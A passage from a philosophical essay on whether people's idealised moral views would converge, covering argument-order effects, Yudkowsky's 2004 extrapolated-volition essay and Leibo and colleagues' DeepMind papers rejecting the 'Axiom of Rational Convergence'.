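| Ben | Contract, pain | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Ben, in Ana's order | Pain, contract | 48 | 74 | 74 |

Ana hears the pain argument first and moves from 52 to 76. The contract argument's conclusion is then 76 points from her view, so she dismisses it. Ben hears the contract argument first and moves from 48 to 24, after which the pain argument seems absurd to him. They began 4 points apart and end 52 points apart, although they heard the same arguments and judged them by the same rule. If they go over the arguments again in the same orders, the gap widens further, with Ana moving to 88 and Ben to 12.

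If Ben had heard the arguments in Ana's order, he would have finished at 74, 2 points from her. An experimenter who always presented the pain argument first would therefore report that reflection makes people's views converge in favour of animals. If the contract argument always came first, Ana would finish at 26 and Ben at 24, and the experimenter would report that reflection makes views converge against animals.

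The difference in starting points has little effect here. If both had started at 52, the order of the arguments alone would have put them 50 points apart. Two people could therefore have the same moral procedure and still reach opposite verdicts after hearing every argument. The shared-computation thesis requires people's procedures to be insensitive to order as well as similar.

A defender can reply that an ideal reasoner would not behave like Ana or Ben. Someone who updates by Bayes' theorem reaches the same odds whatever order the evidence arrives in, because the order in which likelihood ratios are multiplied doesn't affect their product. Dismissing an argument because of what one heard first looks like a mistake that idealisation ought to remove. This reply is strong when the arguments are evidence about a fact. It is weaker when an argument changes what a person cares about or counts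 as a reason, because the person may then weigh later arguments differently without making an error.

Yudkowsky discussed a similar problem, which he called "spread", in his 2004 essay. A person's extrapolated wishes have spread when several outcomes are likely and nobody can predict which will occur. For instance, you might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that are random or too complicated to calculate. He used "muddle" for wishes that conflict with themselves. If you would refuse a banana when you had one and complain when you didn't, the question of whether you want one has no answer.

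One of his examples is Fred, a hunter-gatherer from imaginary islands who has never heard of artificial intelligence. To find out how Fred would want a powerful AI designed, we would have to imagine educating him for years. Versions of Fred whose lives diverged through chance physical events would probably end up favouring different designs, and the present Fred might not recognise any of these versions as himself. But if someone told him what paperclips are, the present Fred could already say that he would not want a machine to cover the solar system with them.

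Idealisation can increase spread or reduce it. Someone who is unsure what kind of person to become is also unsure about the many decisions that depend on the answer. But a man who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

Averaging over the possible outcomes would hide the problem. Ana ends at 76 if she hears the pain argument first and at 26 if she hears it second. The average is 51, a moderate view she reaches in neither order. Yudkowsky instead treats unpredictability as a reason for caution. His proposal requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now. But it would probably be a good reason not to let anyone destroy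 the cheesecakes we have. He wrote that if human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the attempt "must fail visibly and safely".

This is a sensible way to act without knowing whether people's idealised verdicts agree, but it gives no reason to believe that they do. Every version of Fred objects to the paperclips because that objection takes very little extrapolation. To show that most people's verdicts would coincide on harder questions, we would need evidence, for each person separately, that the verdict did not depend much on chance or order.

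### Against rational convergence

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), mainly at Google DeepMind, make the most direct attack on idealised agreement in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, which discusses how AI systems should behave among people who disagree. They deny that people build their moralities on a shared human core. They use the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thin morality (abstract principles such as fairness) and thick morality (a particular culture's detailed rules about matters such as honour, duty and piety). In their view, people acquire a whole thick morality from their culture, feel violations of its purely local rules as strongly as violations of rules that other cultures share, and can't easily tell the two kinds of rule apart.

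Leibo and colleagues also doubt that arguments do much to change norms. People follow many norms that they can't state precisely, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, and a good argument seldom changes such a norm. A law may be more effective. People sometimes obey a new law at first only while an official is watching, then come to endorse it after years of obeying it. Their eventual agreement is sincere, but it comes from habit, much like the arational convergence that Hassan describes.

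In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It says that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on a single correct set of beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They instead treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together despite it.

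A serious challenge to the shared-computation thesis is that communities differ about what counts as a good argument. Some rely on repeatable experiments or strict logic, and others on sacred texts or the wisdom of elders. On Arbital's account, a person's standards for valid arguments are part of that person's moral function. An extrapolation that respected those standards would therefore give a scriptural argument great weight for one person and none for another. If it imposed a single standard on both, any resulting agreement might come from that standard.

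They also explain how people can appear to agree more than they do. A person who loses a lawsuit may obey the ruling because she accepts the court's authority, fears punishment or benefits from the system as a whole. After the United States Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, federal power made people who still believed in segregation comply. An observer who looked only at behaviour would have overestimated how far their values had changed.

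One answer open to a defender of the thesis is that Yudkowsky's 2004 essay does not assume that people's wishes converge, since it includes instructions for cases where they diverge. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that careful versions of the idea allow for great uncertainty, but object that even these give an imagined, idealised agreement authority over what people value now. That is a reasonable worry about putting the idea into practice, but it has no bearing on whether the idealised verdicts would agree.

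The comparison with geometry also helps the defender. Mathematicians may choose any consistent axiom about parallel lines, but physicists had to measure to find out which geometry describes physical space. Whether reflection leads humans to agree is likewise a question about the world. Leibo and colleagues agree that it needs empirical study, and they think the evidence already shows disagreements that survive more education, information and time to think. Some of this evidence is about people who use their intelligence to defend what they already believe. Idealisation is supposed to correct such motivated reasoning, so we can learn little from this part of the evidence about what people would conclude without it. But a defender who blamed every lasting dispute on motivated reasoning would make the thesis impossible to test.

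The argument from introspection is weaker. Most Spanish speakers can't tell by introspection which of their words came from Arabic, but a linguist can find out by comparing the two languages. Similarly, people may be unable to tell which of their moral rules other cultures share, but anthropologists can still find out.

Although Leibo and colleagues reject the axiom, they accept in the 2025 paper that people everywhere learn some shared thin principles, and that better information and deliberation might settle some disputes. The remaining disagreement is largely about how many moral questions have a common answer, which depends on what counts as a moral question. If rules about manners, dress and religious observance count, there are thousands of them, and reflection seems unlikely to lead every culture to the same ones. The claim that people would agree on most questions is more plausible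 if it covers only serious harms and benefits.

People might also agree on how to settle disputes while still disagreeing about the underlying questions. A Christian who believes in the soul and a Buddhist who denies that it exists could both decide, after reflection, that neither should force the other to convert. A defender of a shared target could count this as agreement on an important moral question. But it might be only a truce that either of them would break once strong enough to win.

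In a thought experiment in Yudkowsky's essay, religious fundamentalists are about to complete the first superintelligent machine and could give it their own morality. They consider what they would say to an atheist who was about to do the same. Each side comes to accept the other's reasons for not imposing its values on everyone else. Leibo and colleagues take the story to mean that the atheist and the fundamentalists have discovered a single underlying volition. It could equally describe people who agree about fairness and almost nothing else. Either way, Yudkowsky invented the ending, and real people with that much power might impose their values anyway.
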